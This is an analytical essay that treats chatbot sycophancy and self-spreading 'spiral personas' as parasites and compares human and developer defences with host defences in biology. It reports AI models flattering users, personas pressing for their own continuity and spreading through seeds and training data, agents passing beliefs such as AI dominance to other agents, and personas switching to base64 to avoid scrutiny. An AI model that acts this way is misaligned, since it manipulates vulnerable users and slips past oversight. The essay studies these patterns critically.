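The release of HH fits the definition best. Its heritable habit of flattery pleased users, their reactions helped HH beat other capable candidates, and the company spread it. The published accounts don't establish that flattery caused the higher return rate, because HH also differed from its rivals in other ways.

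Habitual chatbot use may have seriously harmed some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had crises anyway, and the count has no comparison group. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But distress can also lead people to use a chatbot more, so heavy use may not have caused those outcomes.

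The campaign to keep GPT-4o is a weaker example. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence its users to oppose its retirement. That may well have happened, but people can also defend a product because it helps them, and many campaigners said GPT-4o had helped them with work, disability or loneliness. In the campaign's survey of 604 people, 75% said that GPT-4o had increased their human connections. The respondents were not a random sample, so the survey can't show how common such benefits were, but it would be wrong to assume that all the attachment was harmful.

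Attachment also added very little to the model's total use. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for 190 days after it stopped being the default. Suppose everyone used it while it was the default and 1% chose it afterwards, which is ten times OpenAI's final figure. With a constant number of users, those 190 days would add the equivalent of 1.9 days of full use to the original 451, or about 0.4%. Most of GPT-4o's success came from being the default on a popular service.

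GPT-4o's warmth may have spread much further than its weights. OpenAI says feedback about the model "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a warmer personality and settings to adjust enthusiasm. These models could have acquired GPT-4o's manner without any of its weights, because staff knew what people missed and trained for it. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, and OpenAI's announcement gives no sycophancy scores for the newer models.

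The company also had a commercial reason to listen. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goals that accompanied his message included raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. The Information later reported that ChatGPT's growth had slowed after the colder GPT-5 and picked up again with the two warmer models. Those two models were also better at office tasks, so we can't tell from the growth figures how much the warmth contributed.

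So the campaigners lost the model, but a trait that they valued may have won.

### Who chooses, and what can they see?

OpenAI's staff chose between versions of one product. In the wider market, other people choose between products, and they see very different things.

| Who chooses | What they can easily see | What they often miss | What their choices probably favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using a general chatbot | Tone, speed, quick results | Errors in advice, slow effects | Help and a pleasing manner |
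| Someone using a companion app | How the conversations feel | How they would have felt without it | Comfort and attachment |
| A programmer | Whether the code runs | Hidden flaws | Working code |
| A business buyer | Price, test results, staff complaints | What staff discuss with the model | Reliable work and low prices |
| A service built on someone else's model | Costs, cancellations, use | Why customers stay | Whatever keeps customers |
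| A voter in a public ranking | Two anonymous answers | What happens after the vote | Good first impressions |

Programmers have the best protection against a model's flattery because they can run the code it writes. Business buyers can also test a model on old cases where they know the right answer. But the people who sign the contract may not use the model themselves, and perhaps neither they nor the users check the tasks that are hardest to score.

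Companies may be moving towards customers who can check results. Calcalist's *Code red*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI planned to shift its focus to coding tools and business customers after its rival Anthropic did well with them. Such a shift should reward accurate work more, but it would not necessarily remove flattery from chat, because the same model often serves both business customers and chat users.

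### What public rankings reward

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a public website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies watch the ranking closely. In a December 2025 memo, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena". Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, along with Altman's call for better use of "user signals". Tangermann interprets the plan as a willingness to accept more sycophancy, but the quoted words do not show this.

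Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so brands, defaults and months of attachment can't help a model win. That makes it a fairly clean test of whether people like an answer when they first read it.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. They used a separate AI model to score the answers for accuracy, and estimated how much accuracy and style affected the votes. Accuracy had the largest effect, so a company that wants to climb the ranking has a good reason to make its models more accurate.

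Style mattered too, and people's tastes in it differed widely. The best model for the average user was the best single choice for only 47% of users. The team then simulated a service that knew each user's tastes and picked among ten models' answers to each question. The answers it picked beat the best single model's answers 65% of the time, although they came from models with lower average benchmark scores.

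This suggests that people's varied tastes can keep many kinds of model in use, as Boudry expects from his comparison with dog breeds. But the analysis measured features such as length, tables, emoji and positive tone, and didn't measure flattery separately, so it can't show whether people's tastes in praise vary as widely.

### Grief when companions change

People who use a chatbot for company have few outside checks on it, and losing it can hurt. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by De Freitas, whose team also ran the experiment on farewell messages. The study covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and the arrival of GPT-5. Replika made its change after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children.

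| Reddit forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Share of attachment-loss posts that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Users of both services wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Some of the negative posts about ChatGPT may have been ordinary complaints, because GPT-5's abilities also disappointed people. But posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common. The study counted words and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post on these forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than the average user.

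De Freitas does not consider attachment harmful in itself, since it can give people security and support. He warns that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product. Users' grief over a change therefore doesn't show whether the old version was good or bad for them.

The study also didn't measure whether grieving users stayed or left, so it can't show that attachment raises a companion's fitness. But it does suggest how attachment could protect a harmful habit from removal, since a company that discovers one may have to upset its most devoted customers to get rid of it. Replika's owner made its change under pressure from a regulator, while OpenAI acted voluntarily and partly reversed its change within days.

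### How easily do people switch?

Making it easy to switch chatbots does not reliably protect people from flattery. When people can leave at any moment, a chatbot's maker has more reason to please them, and it can do so with compliments as well as better answers. The maker would gain little from making people more attached to the chatbot if they could never leave.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in online technology communities in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and 53% had used at least three. Users said they chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, and DeepSeek because other people recommended it. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible.

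That conclusion seems too strong. Someone can use three chatbots for work and still confide in only one. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had come from a competitor. Habit could explain the difference, but people who have already left one product may also be harder to please. And the technology enthusiasts in this sample probably switch more readily than most people.

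Developers' behaviour is easier to observe. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to many companies' models, switching models takes little effort. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights are not public, handled about 80% of the text there. They cost about six times as much as open models, which reached about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, and the American models' total use was still growing, but the fall is large enough to show that developers will switch when a rival offers better value.

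Some users stay with a model because it helps them, as when it solves a programmer's problem. OpenRouter's study, *State of AI* (2026), describes a "Glass Slipper" effect, in which people who find a model that suits their needs early on tend to stay with it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that popular apps use several models at once, and that when a new Claude Sonnet came out, it took users mainly from older versions of Claude Sonnet. A lineage can therefore keep its customers even though each version soon disappears.

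*The Reaction of Financial Markets* points out that a user's past conversations, and the personalisation based on them, do not easily move to another company. A person who has told one chatbot about a divorce, a diagnosis and a difficult boss would have to start again with another. This can keep people using a mediocre chatbot even if it does nothing to encourage them to stay. Before attributing users' loyalty to a model's manner, an investigator should check how many would leave if they could take their history with them.

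### Does more competition protect users?

Economists and computer scientists have modelled markets in which AI providers compete for users with different needs, and found that more choice doesn't always help. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that each pick one model to offer, while users go to whichever platform suits them best.

In their example, half of the users belong to group A and half to group B. Model 1 gives group A a benefit of 0.90 and group B 0.35. Model 2 gives group A 0.85 and group B 0.80. Two platforms compete, and a platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the benefit they get. One platform offers model 1 and attracts group A, and the other offers model 2 and attracts group B. The average benefit across all users is 0.85.

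A third model then enters, and the average falls to 0.84. Scores of 0.92 for group A and 0.76 for group B (my illustration) would give this average. The first platform adopts the new model because group A likes it better. The second platform would get a payoff of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 if it kept group B to itself, but 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 if it also adopted the new model and got half of all users. So both platforms offer the new model, and group B loses the one that suited it better.

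Users in this example know exactly what benefits them. If they instead chose by how much they enjoyed the answers, the same competition could lead every platform to use the most flattering model.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for providers that can treat each user differently. Under a condition it calls weak market alignment, competition gives every user nearly as much benefit as a benchmark based on information that the providers share. Without personalisation, every user can end up very badly off even when that condition holds.

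The condition is roughly that some weighted sum of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, matches the user's interest. For example, let *u* be a user's benefit and *e* the extra time the user spends chatting for no benefit. An advertising company, which profits from the extra time, might want *u* + *e*, while a company with a flat monthly fee might want *u* − *e*. The two interests add up to 2*u*, so the condition holds even though neither company wants exactly what is good for the user. If all the companies sell advertising, they all want *u* + *e*, and no such sum can remove the *e*, however many companies there are.

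## Trace chatbot personas that spread through text

Companies choose which models to release but not what users paste into them. In 2025 some ChatGPT users came to believe that their chatbot had woken up, and some of them posted text online that made other people's chatbots take on a similar character. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) called these characters "spiral personas" because they repeatedly used the spiral as a symbol of consciousness and growth. The texts are persona patterns, and the users who carry them between chats are their hosts.

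### What Lopez found

Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand because an AI assistant might have sabotaged the work.

In her typical case, a user of GPT-4o reported in April 2025 that an entity had "emerged" in the chat. In May the user posted a long manifesto on the persona's behalf in forums about AI sentience, and posts about the user's earlier interests became less common. The user and the persona then started a project. Some pairs wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in a stranger's chatbot. Some wrote "spores", longer records of one particular persona, so that it could continue in a new chat or in another company's model. Others founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models. By July some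 accounts posted almost nothing written by a person. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI briefly removed GPT-4o.

Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and they produced a persona of the right kind about half the time. So the text can transfer the persona to a model that rarely adopts it unprompted. GPT-4o, though, sometimes adopted these personas without a seed, and Lopez thinks it was nearly the only model that did.

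Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. A few appeared early in the year, and then the number surged at the start of April, several weeks before OpenAI released the version it later withdrew for flattering users. She mainly suspects that an update on 27 March caused the surge. Users often credited ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, but OpenAI launched that on 10 April, after the surge had begun.

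A search of public posts finds only people who post, so it can't show how often a persona leads its user to publish anything. Lopez calls the projects "a very consistent development", but only about 30% of the personas tracked by the nonprofit CivAI went on to organise one, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). Searching for spirals also makes the personas seem more alike than they are. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group. People who discuss such things on Reddit may be more willing to post about an awakened chatbot.

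Her judgment about harm is also hard to check. She thinks most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, although psychosis was the exception and some cases seemed benign. She left out most details of the delusions to protect the users from hostile attention, so readers have to take her word that most of the personas were harmful.

### The pattern and the persona

Lopez treats the persona as the parasite. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in models, people and posts. He compares this pattern to a virus, which can't move or act by itself. On this view, the persona is more like a symptom.

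A symptom can help a persona spread even if it is sincere. Suppose that two personas are equally kind, but one expresses grief whenever a chat is about to end. Its user is more likely to save a spore, and perhaps to post it so that others can keep the persona going. Expressions of grief will then become more common among the personas that people pass on, even if no persona deceives anyone and whether or not any chatbot feels grief. Lopez noticed that many personas used the word "ache" for their lack of continuity between chats, which could have this origin or several others.

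So a kind persona can belong to a pattern that spreads at people's expense. An investigator would learn more about whether it does from what happens to the users and where the text goes next than from talking to the persona. The persona's claims may still be true. Douglas says that we have reason to be cautious about what these personas argue, but no blanket right to ignore it.

One reader replied that a persona that knew it was part of a parasite could plan its spread, so it should spread better than one that didn't. That may be true where nobody monitors the personas. But Douglas pointed out in a similar exchange that if developers screen for malicious intent, the patterns that get through will be those whose personas mean well and happen to replicate.

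### Transmission and virulence

Virulence is the harm that a parasite does to its host. A parasite that takes more from its host may spread faster, but it may also kill or disable the host before it has spread much. Biologists call this the trade-off between transmission and virulence. In its simplest form, the number of new hosts is the rate of spread multiplied by the time for which the host keeps spreading the parasite. Here are some invented figures for persona patterns:

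| Pattern | New hosts per month | Chance each month that the user stops | Average months | New hosts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 5% | 20 | 2 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 40% | 2.5 | 1 |

Selection favours the moderate pattern here rather than the mildest. This result depends on how people react to a user in crisis. If a public breakdown drew enough attention for the severe pattern to gain 1.5 hosts a month, that pattern would reach 3.75 hosts in total, and selection would favour it instead.

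Douglas applies this trade-off to four routes by which a persona pattern can spread:

| Route | What the user has to keep doing | Harm to users that the route can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting relationship with one user | Coming back to the chatbot | Low, and the user may even benefit |
| Public posting | Staying well enough to post | Higher |
| Entry into training data | Nothing, once the text is online | Highest |
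| Passage between AIs | Nothing | No limit from selection, though harm need not rise |

Personas marked "Low" in the first row can still be harmful. Douglas worries about personas that win as much devotion as possible while leaving the user just able to function, and he includes AI romantic partners among them.

Private chats can also go much worse than that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes one user who, through discussions of science fiction, came to believe that they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them. In another case, the exchanges became increasingly ritualised, with themes that included AI sentience, distress and self-harm. Because these logs are all of delusional conversations, they can't show how often private relationships turn out badly, but they do show that a private setting doesn't always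 keep the harm low. Selection would also take time to produce milder patterns, and a persona that arose last week in one person's chat hasn't yet undergone any such selection.

### How much text does a training run need?

Douglas's reasoning about training data also has to assume that a small amount of text is enough for a harmful pattern to spread. Otherwise the pattern doesn't escape the trade-off. A manifesto stays online after its author stops writing, but someone who writes for 20 months will still upload more than someone who collapses after two months.

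A small amount of text sometimes seems to be enough to influence what language models say. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it on a preprint server. Language models later told people who asked for medical information that the condition was real. The paper also cites research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in training data. In that research, the amount of planted text needed did not grow with the size of the training set.

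An invented disease is an easy case, however, because no other text contradicts it. A spiral manifesto competes with everything else a model learns about how an assistant behaves, including in the later training developers use to shape its manner. Some chatbots also search the web, so they could repeat a bogus paper without having trained on it.

We also can't assume that a newer model that talks about spirals learned to do so from the posts of 2025. Lopez elicited similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the boom. To show that the posts matter, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with the spiral posts and one without, and compare how readily each adopts the persona. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

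### Passing beliefs from one AI to another

The route between AIs is the only one of the four that researchers have tested under controlled conditions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as files and messages. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers instructed one agent to hold a belief and spread it, and let it message the others. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file contained clear advocacy of the belief at the end.

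The team searched for instructions that spread well by having a language model write variants over several generations and keeping those that infected the most agents. This selection for transmission worked. For example, agents left their coding to design a whale translation project.

Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Three of the six models tested resisted the idea completely, probably because their developers had trained them to reject it. Douglas reasoned that nothing selects against harm to people once people are no longer involved in the copying, but in these experiments the resistance of those three models did. This protection depends on the training, and it varied a lot between companies.

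In the other set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had written to files. If each meeting passes on a belief with probability *p*, the belief reaches a growing number of agents only when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is more than five at 20%. Some beliefs were almost intact after being passed on ten times. Others changed on the way, usually into something the agents found more acceptable. One chain started with a message about American dominance and ended with a document about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system, but the text spread just as well after it had lost its original message.

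That last result is good evidence for Douglas's distinction between the pattern and what it seems to be about. But the team designed the first instructions and chose which versions to breed from, so the experiment shows what selection can do to such text without showing that such selection has happened on Reddit.

### Four predictions, ten months later

Douglas published his predictions on 16 February 2026, three days after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The retirement makes them harder to test because most of the known cases had started with GPT-4o.

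He expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, each suited to a particular route and kind of user. He said this was probably his most falsifiable prediction. Continued uniformity in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that used several routes at once would count against the whole parasite comparison.

There is more variety now. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys a market of apps that promise spiritual awakening through AI. An entrepreneur with about 700,000 Instagram followers launched a persona called The Architect as a free version of ChatGPT, moved it to his own platform, and now sells it as a premium feature of a streaming service. Other apps let customers talk to their own "higher self" or to an imitation of a famous guru. But people designed these products to sell, and Pollak is struck by how similar they are: each has a named guide, a long memory,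 rituals, and long affirming answers. They look more like a new business than like strains that diverged under selection.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a more tempting example, but the relevant events happened before Douglas made his prediction. The site opened in late January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days (Hyde, 2026, *Prophet bots*). Some of the agents formed a religion called Crustafarianism, which uses lobster imagery instead of spirals. The agents' owners can prompt them to have particular personalities (NPR, 2026), so it isn't clear how much of the religion came from the agents.

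Lopez's original cases often combined several routes, with the same pair posting manifestos, saving spores and writing for future training data. Nothing published since shows these activities separating, so on the public evidence the first prediction has failed. Douglas allowed that a small phenomenon might go through too few generations for strains to form, and conceded that the parasite comparison would then be of little use for predicting what happens next.

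His second prediction was that personas would converge on features that help them survive copying, such as a wish for continuity, advocacy for AI rights and writing seeds, while decorative features such as spirals would drift. The prediction about convergence looks right. CivAI found that users had moved spiral personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and that similar themes appeared across them. Themes of consciousness and persistence also kept emerging in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, largely regardless of which belief the team was trying to spread.

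The decoration has been surprisingly stable, though. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still describes the spiral as the central image of these communities, and words like "resonance" and "mirrors" also recurred in the agent experiments. Douglas had already suggested that spirals might themselves help the personas spread, through their association with recursion and growth. That is possible, but the prediction then fits whether the decoration changes or stays the same, so it doesn't tell us much.

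Third, he expected personas to evolve ways around countermeasures within months. Lopez had already seen two personas switch to base64, a simple encoding that most people can't read at sight, and others write in strings of symbols. She asked several models to translate one of the symbolic messages, but their versions agreed only on vague themes such as freedom and community, so the symbols worked poorly as a code. Since then, the clearest evasion has come from people. In July 2026 at least two large Chinese platforms deleted the companions that users had created. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature based on interviews with more than ten people, describes users who tried to save companions they loved by exporting chat logs of over a million characters and loading them into programs on their own computers. These users planned what they did, whereas Douglas predicted evasion that arises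 by selection, and there is still no good evidence of that.

The last prediction was that harm would split between very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between. Douglas was particularly unsure about this one, and nobody has the data to test it. Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions, now thinks much of the wider experience may be benign or valuable. But psychiatrists see the worst cases and journalists write about the most dramatic ones, so moderate harm, such as a chatbot wasting an hour of someone's time every evening, would seem rare even if it were common.

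### Do users spread these texts out of kindness?

A commenter on Lopez's post objected to calling the behaviour parasitism, since users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid. If you believed that a conscious being was trapped in a chat window and would vanish when you closed it, it would be natural to post strange text on Reddit. On this view the behaviour is misguided altruism, and the word "parasitism" leaves out what the users believe, much like describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe.

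Lopez replied that the hosts' motives don't matter, because an infected ant could feel delighted about its infection and the fungus would still be a parasite. Another commenter pointed out that the patterns that spread best will include claims of sentience whether or not they are sentient. Both replies seem right to me, but neither explains what the objector wanted to know, which is why people pass on this text and ignore nearly everything else a chatbot tells them.

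Kindness could well be a large part of that account. It explains why the users act, while selection would explain why the texts that reach them are so good at prompting kindness. Whether this counts as host manipulation depends on how much the users lose. A user who gives up friends and sleep for a being that doesn't exist has lost a great deal, however generous the motive, but one who enjoys an odd hobby and a few new acquaintances may have lost nothing.

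### Is it selection between texts at all?

A commenter on Douglas's post offered a simpler explanation. Vaguely spiritual prose is common in training text, and some users respond to it very enthusiastically. A model trained on approval or engagement will therefore learn to produce it when a conversation drifts that way, and perhaps to steer susceptible users towards it. On this account, the seeds and secret codes are incidental. As evidence, the commenter noted that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

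Two findings suggest that the same personas and ideas arose separately in many chats. Gemma 3 4B could produce the pattern without exposure to the boom, and Lopez reports that some users were upset to find that strangers had published "their" insights. If most personas arose separately, they are not copies of one another, and counting them is weak evidence of how well any text spreads.

Under this explanation, selection could still have acted during training, where users' reactions may have favoured a habit in GPT-4o's weights. It could also have acted on the seeds that people shared. Researchers could test this second possibility by collecting dated seeds and running them all on one unchanged model. If selection improved the seeds, later ones should bring out the persona more reliably, and those that people reposted most should do better than those they ignored. Even then, users might have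 improved the seeds deliberately, since Lopez found that some pairs tested them before posting.

Douglas himself points out that models change within months, which may be too fast for a lineage of personas to last. The evidence since February is mixed. According to TechRepublic, spiral posts fell sharply after GPT-4o's retirement, but about half of the accounts Lopez had recorded were still active and devoted to the subject in August 2026. A persona pattern can therefore outlast the model it began in. But if existing accounts stay active and few new ones join, the pattern is surviving without growing.

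### Does the underlying model get more use?

The effect on total use must have been tiny. Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and cited a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, or roughly one case for every 19,000 users. Even if the person in each case used ChatGPT 20 times as much as the average user, these people would account for about 0.1% of its use, and some of them would have been heavy users anyway.

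They don't seem to have recruited many others either. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report by The Verge that many spiral accounts drew little or no engagement.

A persona pattern that moves easily between models also gives no single model much of an advantage, and its spread can draw users away from the model where it started. A spore that a user writes with GPT-4o and loads into Claude adds to Claude's use and may reduce GPT-4o's. The Chinese users who moved their companions to their own computers took their conversations away from the original platforms. GPT-4o's unusual tendency to take on these personas, however, was part of the model itself and could have kept some users loyal, including some who campaigned for its return.

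Commercial products may matter more than seeds. One of the awakening apps in Pollak's survey runs on ChatGPT, according to its own disclosure, so each conversation adds to the use of OpenAI's models. The streaming service that hosts The Architect claims more than two million prompts to its AI guides in the first sixty days of testing, or about 33,000 a day. Some of those customers would otherwise have asked an ordinary chatbot the same questions. To find out how many, a company would need to track people's use of several services before and after they took up a persona, and compare it with that of equally heavy users who never did.

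## Judge the defences that people, developers and law can mount

Animals have many defences against parasites, but biologists know much less about defences against parasites' manipulation of their hosts' behaviour. This manipulation has existed for hundreds of millions of years, so we might expect good defences to have evolved, but an experiment that tried to breed one had only partial success.

### How hosts protect themselves

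A host can avoid infection, clear it, resist the change in its behaviour, or limit the damage. In *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, de Roode and Lefèvre (2012) give examples that show how much even a simple defence can disadvantage a host. The young of the cotton moth grow better on cotton than on alfalfa, but females strongly prefer to lay their eggs on alfalfa, where a parasitic wasp attacks fewer of them. Avoidance also produces false alarms. Gypsy moth caterpillars refuse leaves carrying the bodies of caterpillars killed by a virus, but they also refuse leaves with uninfected bodies or smears of molasses.

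Members of a group can help clear each other's infections. Termites, for example, groom infected nestmates and can remove more than 80% of the fungal spores from their bodies.

A host that limits the damage from a parasite often helps the parasite too. In one leaf beetle species, males with a life-shortening mite mate more often, which makes up for some of the offspring they would have lost but also spreads the mite to more partners. Limiting the damage also takes resources. In the fish model by Jensen and colleagues, infected fish grew faster only when they had enough food. Where food was scarce, heavily infected fish took bigger risks but still grew more slowly and had little chance of surviving.

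There is less evidence of resistance to manipulation. Hafer‐Hahmann cites a study of small crustaceans in which populations previously exposed to a manipulative worm changed less when infected than a population that had never been exposed to it. Even partial resistance can help, because a host that delays its death may reproduce once more.

Defences can also make parasites more harmful. De Roode and Lefèvre explain that if hosts slow a parasite's growth or tolerate its effects, selection can favour faster-growing parasites, which do more damage in hosts without the defence. Users who learn to discount a chatbot's praise might have a similar effect. If most people mentally halve every compliment, a chatbot must give twice as much praise to get the same thumbs up, and training on thumbs up will tend to make it do so. Someone who takes compliments at face value is then flattered twice as much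 as before.

### Brains that are hard to hijack

*Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) argues that manipulation by parasites may have shaped how brains work. Much of the argument is speculative, as Del Giudice acknowledges, but it suggests several defences. A barrier between the blood and the brain keeps out many parasites and their chemicals. Brains may use signals that take a lot of resources for a small parasite to make, or that are toxic to it, as dopamine can be. They may combine several chemicals or release them in timed pulses, which are harder to imitate than a steady rise in one substance. They also have backups and feedback that can keep behaviour normal when one signal goes wrong.

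Signals seem to differ in how easily a parasite could fake them. Injecting serotonin into small crustaceans called gammarids reproduces the whole set of changes that a parasitic worm causes. Raising dopamine in rodents does not make them approach cats, and may even make them more cautious. *Toxoplasma* appears to act partly through dopamine, so it must be doing something more complicated. Parasites can also get around signals that take a lot of resources to make. Most get the host to produce more of the chemical instead of making it themselves.

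In a company that trains on thumbs up, approval alone is enough to produce the whole response, as serotonin is in a gammarid. A company that also required a good rating a month later, a passed test and an expert's approval would be harder to fool. Del Giudice cites modelling by Chastain and colleagues in which the time a parasite needs to break a code rises steeply as the code becomes more complex. But more signals help only if they can give different results. Flattery may increase both thumbs up and return visits, so requiring both might add little protection.

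Del Giudice also suggests that large, warm brains may be able to "outcompute" parasites, which would help explain why there is no established case of a parasite evolving to manipulate humans, apart from simple symptoms such as coughing. This shouldn't reassure us about chatbots, because the argument depends on parasites being tiny and having very little capacity for computation, and neither is true of a large language model.

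### Breeding copepods to resist

Hafer‐Hahmann's 2019 experiment tested how quickly hosts can evolve resistance. The hosts were copepods. Their tapeworm makes them less active at first, then more active once it is ready to move into a fish. To imitate a predator's attack, she dropped plates of copepods by about three millimetres, then recorded how much each animal moved over a minute and a half. She measured manipulation as the difference in movement before and after the worm was ready.

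She set aside a random quarter of the infected copepods as controls. From the rest she chose the third that changed most and the third that changed least, and bred each group separately for three generations. The worms always came from the same unselected stock, so only the hosts could evolve.

The two selected lines diverged in the intended direction, although neither differed clearly from the controls. But the copepods bred for susceptibility were also more active in general, even in some comparisons where they carried no worm. Selection had at least partly changed the animals' baseline activity rather than their response to the parasite. Hafer‐Hahmann had measured the difference between two recordings to avoid this problem.

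*Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2019) describes a similar experiment that applied selection to the parasitic worms instead of their hosts. After three generations, the strength of manipulation had changed, with no obvious harm to the worms. At least in this pair of species, the parasite evolved more readily than the host.

### When resistance costs more than it saves

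Hosts may also fail to evolve resistance because it isn't worth having. *Host–microbiome coevolution can promote cooperation in a rock–paper–scissors dynamics* (Lewin-Epstein and Hadany, 2020) models hosts that each carry one of two microbes. One microbe makes its host help other hosts, which reduces the helper's fitness by *c*. The other does not affect behaviour. Some hosts have a gene that blocks the manipulation but reduces their fitness by *δ*.

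Let *q* be the proportion of non-resistant hosts that carry the manipulative microbe. These non-resistant hosts lose *qc* on average by helping, while every resistant host loses *δ*. Resistance therefore spreads only when

*q* > *δ*/*c*.

If *δ* is larger than *c*, resistance never gives a host a net benefit, and the manipulated behaviour can spread to the whole population, provided that the help is valuable enough to its recipients. With *c* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.03, resistance gives a net benefit only while more than 60% of non-resistant hosts carry the manipulative microbe.

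When resistance harms a host less than being manipulated does, the population can cycle. Resistant hosts do well when most others are manipulated. As resistance spreads, the manipulative microbe loses its advantage, and a rival that is better at moving between hosts replaces it. The resistance gene then harms its hosts without benefiting them, so hosts without it take over, and the manipulative microbe can return. With the numbers above, the swings gradually shrink towards a stable mixture if the recipient of help gains six times what the helper loses, but grow if the ratio is ten.

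The model doesn't fully fit chatbots, because its microbes pass from parent to offspring and its manipulated hosts help one another. But its condition for resistance is more general. Suppose (with invented numbers) that checking an answer takes two minutes, and that believing a flattering one wastes 40 minutes on average. Checking every answer saves time only if more than 5% of answers are flattering. Once flattery falls below that level, people have a good reason to stop checking, and flattery can rise again. A company might likewise drop its sycophancy tests after several clean releases because they seem to be a waste of money.

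### Who adapts faster?

Biologists usually expect parasites to adapt faster than their hosts, because parasites have larger populations, shorter generations and higher mutation rates. Parasites also have more to lose, since one that fails to infect a host leaves no offspring, while a host that fails to defend itself usually loses only part of its reproduction. De Roode and Lefèvre call this the life-dinner principle, after the idea that the rabbit runs for its life but the fox only for its dinner.

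*Complex adaptive responses during antagonistic coevolution between Tribolium castaneum and its natural parasite Nosema whitei* describes how hosts can still resist parasites through sexual reproduction, which produces varied offspring and can prevent a parasite from adapting to all of them. The field evidence is mixed. De Roode and Lefèvre report that 30 of 54 studies found neither hosts nor parasites better adapted to their local opponents, though many such studies ignored defensive behaviour.

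Users probably adapt more slowly than chatbots do. One flattering answer usually does a user little harm, so users have little reason to guard against flattery, while a chatbot habit that never wins approval can disappear in training. Differences between users offer some protection, but personalisation may weaken it. Del Giudice points out that many parasites get only one test of success per host, such as whether a predator eats the host, and that adapting to one host makes them worse at infecting the next. But a chatbot with a memory gets a new reaction after every answer and doesn't have to treat its next user the same way.

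Developers can act much faster than users, since they can withdraw a version within days. Legislators are much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

### Matching the defences

| Human defence | Nearest host defence | Who bears the cost | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn to recognise flattery | Resisting manipulation | Users, in time and attention | The people most at risk may enjoy it most |
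| Developers keep quick reactions out of training | Avoiding infection | Developers, in lost information and perhaps lost use | The same reactions still decide releases |
| Developers test for sycophancy before release | Avoiding infection | Developers, in staff time and delays | The model flatters in ways the test misses |
| Developers measure welfare over months | Detecting an infection | Developers, and users harmed in the meantime | New models arrive before the results |
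| Developers retire a harmful model | Clearing infection | Attached users and the developer | The successor has the same habit |
| Buyers run independent tests | Resisting manipulation | The buyer's staff | The buyer and the users want different things |
| Legislators restrict manipulation | Shared defence, as in a termite colony | Companies, regulators and some users | The law covers the harm but not its source |

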